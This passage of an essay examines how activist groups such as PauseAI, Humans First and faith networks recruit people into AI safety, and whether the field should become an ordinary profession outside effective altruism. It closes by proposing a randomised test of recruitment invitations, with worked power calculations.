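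PauseAI's recruitment route overlaps with the older one. Its leaders cite Snow and McAdam on the importance of friendship, and train volunteers to recruit people they know. In Germany, PauseAI finds some of its local leaders through EA and AI safety groups. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, had worked at a think tank on wild animal welfare, a typical EA cause.

PauseAI reaches different people when it works with other movements. In February 2026 it organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, whose founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people came. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes picture-book illustrators who feared for their work and many people worried about the water that data centres use. The reporter asked some marchers about that week's biggest AI story, Anthropic's dispute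 with the Pentagon, and they hadn't been following it.

But these people are weak evidence that a filter has disappeared. An illustrator who marches because a company copied her drawings may never have agreed with AI safety's ideas. PauseAI's Australian director estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI has brought in new people partly by giving them more positions to agree with.

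Conservative and religious campaigns have gone further in changing the culture. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall for both Trump supporters and left-wing activists. A month later it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran. Explaining why left and right couldn't work together, she told the Washington Examiner, "Our lexicon is different" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Lichterman's environmentalists had the same trouble. Some Trump allies offer another explanation, that EA donors wanted a conservative front. Kremer denies this and says the group has taken no money from Moskovitz.

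Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a Humans First letter that May asking him to require government approval of the most powerful models. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) reported that more than 30 pastors signed too. A pastor can bring a whole congregation into a movement, much as churches did in the Montgomery bus boycott. Faith Leaders for Secure AI offers sermon ideas and an eight-week study course for small groups. So far, though, the evidence consists of leaders' signatures, and nobody has counted how many congregants have followed them.

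Other newcomers join because of a local grievance. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes a musician in Boise who found that an AI had made songs from copyrighted music, and two Indiana farmers who campaigned against county officials over a data centre 300 yards from their home. None of them had been politically active before. Parents' groups belong to the same loose coalition. The evidence on unions is poor. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, lists them among supporters of a ban on superintelligence but doesn't describe what their members did.

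### Do campaigners become researchers?

A few campaign volunteers later take research or policy jobs, according to people who know them. One LessWrong user says that several talented researchers entered alignment because of PauseAI. No campaign has published how many of its volunteers later took such jobs, so this remark is nearly all the evidence on moves into research.

There is more evidence of influence on policy, mostly by people who kept their ordinary jobs. PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) reports that a network of Christian thinkers in the United States formed a working group that helped shape the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. These people got into policy without going through a fellowship or an EA group, but they had their own insiders. For example,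 one member of the Christian network knew whom to call at Steve Bannon's podcast.

People also move the other way. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, left a ten-year career in deep learning to campaign. In January 2026, Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, an American group that seeks parents, students and rural volunteers. In August, Gates handed it to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay.

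Letting anyone join also has drawbacks. The suspect in an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026 had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. The group had to answer for him, even though one man's case is not evidence about the other members.

A group that leaves EA's culture still has a culture of its own. Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that in PauseAI "no one is here for an in-group or glory or an easy life". On X she tells people at AI companies that their work is morally wrong, and she has also criticised people in AI policy who associate with them. One of those people says her attacks are personal and make it hard to work with her organisation. A reader who looked through her posts found much in them appealing and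 considered donating. A blunt tone evidently attracts some people and puts off others in a protest group too, though they may not be the same people as with LessWrong's tone.

### An ordinary profession?

Tom Barnes (2023) argued in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that AI safety should separate from EA and grow within the AI and machine learning communities, while EA developed its other causes. EA would then relate to AI safety roughly as it does to global health, supplying some money and people to a field that would exist without it. Barnes called this rough speculation, but the comparison is a good one. A malaria researcher doesn't need an opinion on effective altruism, and few people would say malaria research suffers for it. An engineer who fears AI shouldn't need one either, and as more people come to share that fear, the field will lose more of them if they have to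 enter through EA.

The comparison with malaria research is weakest on incentives. AI companies pay very well for skills that make models more powerful, and malaria researchers face no comparable incentive to work against their field's goal. If AI safety became an ordinary profession, it would take its habits from those companies and from university departments. It would also inherit their filters, such as a preference for people with the right degrees, and a workforce with about three men per woman.

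People who recruit through EA reply that AI safety isn't ready to be an ordinary profession, because it has no settled method to teach. Some worries, such as a small group using AI to seize power, became prominent only recently, and few people study others, such as what people might owe to AI systems. Such work needs people who will drop a project when the reasons for it no longer hold. EA trains its members to ask what would do the most good and why, and gives them friends who respect them for turning down a lucrative job. A grantmaker who funds both communities thinks effective altruists still outperform others, person for person, at founding useful research agendas.

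The argument is serious, since a field with no moral purpose of its own would probably drift towards whatever paid best. But nobody has measured whether EA's training produces the flexibility. One sympathetic reader doubted that teaching the concepts did much, except for people who already thought that way. On that view, EA mostly finds such people and introduces them to each other, which another community could also do. FTX also casts doubt on the claim that explicit moral reasoning protects people from the temptations of money.

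The worry about dilution is about how many people enter the field. It would apply just as well if every newcomer came from an EA group, and a programme can change whom it admits without growing. Critics whom Kidd answered in 2023 said that programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than the field had jobs for, and that some would end up making AI more capable. Both concerns are more pressing now. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked full-time in the field a year earlier. Established researchers can't pass on much judgement to newcomers who outnumber them two to one.

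### A test that programmes could run

Cheryan changed the objects in a room and measured who wanted to study there. A training programme with enough reach, such as BlueDot, could run a similar test by varying the invitations it sends and measuring who responds.

First it would send everyone a short survey that measured how far they agreed with the ideas and whether they liked blunt argument, and keep only those who agreed. A computer would then randomly assign each person one of two invitations to the same introductory event. The standard one would use the field's own voice, with a reading list and a promise of rigorous debate. The plain one would describe the same content in everyday words. In the terms of the earlier example, the result to look for is

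D = (change in avoiders' turnout) − (change in arguers' turnout),

where each change is turnout with the plain invitation minus turnout with the standard one. Suppose the standard invitation brings in 40 per cent of arguers and 20 per cent of avoiders. The plain one could have several effects.

| Turnout with the plain invitation, arguers / avoiders (%) | D (points) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
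| 40 / 40 | 20 | The standard wording was keeping avoiders away |
| 50 / 30 | 0 | The plain wording is a better advert, but the gap remains |
| 40 / 20 | 0 | Wording makes no difference at this stage |
| 30 / 30 | 20 | The plain wording gains avoiders and loses arguers |

The first and last rows have the same D, but only the last shows a loss of arguers, so a programme should publish all four turnout figures. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a D of 20 points, it would need about 700 people, split evenly among the four combinations of person and invitation. For a D of 10 points, it would need about 2,700. At NYU, fewer than one student in eleven was very sympathetic to EA, so a campus group would have to survey nearly 8,000 students to find 700 who were. A large online course or several groups together could manage this.

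The setting of a first meeting is a little harder to test because people in the same room affect one another. The programme would therefore randomise whole discussion groups, assigning some to a debate and others to a small project. If groups had eight members who behaved slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the programme would need 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many people, or about 930 instead of 700.

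The programme should measure retention as well as turnout, because if the extra avoiders came once and left within a month, the filter would only have moved to a later stage. Assessors who don't know which invitation each participant received could grade the projects to test the fear of dilution. Equal grades across the invitations would seriously weaken that fear, and lower ones would show how much quality the programme was giving up. Thomas-Walters suggests a longer-term measure, whether someone works full-time on AI safety after 18 months. The programme should publish its measures and planned analysis before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever measures look best.

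In a discussion of her audit, a reader proposed that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that the field may have only a few years left, that mentors are volunteers who won't work with people they didn't choose, and that the important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first two objections hardly apply to invitations, since no mentor has to accept anyone and no strong applicant loses a place.

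Programmes could also learn from records they already have. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, on the assumption that both groups are almost equally able. If getting a place affected the careers of outsiders, who have no friends in the field, more than those of insiders, giving outsiders more places would add more people to the field. Only a few dozen applicants per round are likely to be that close to the cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their records, with the applicants' consent.
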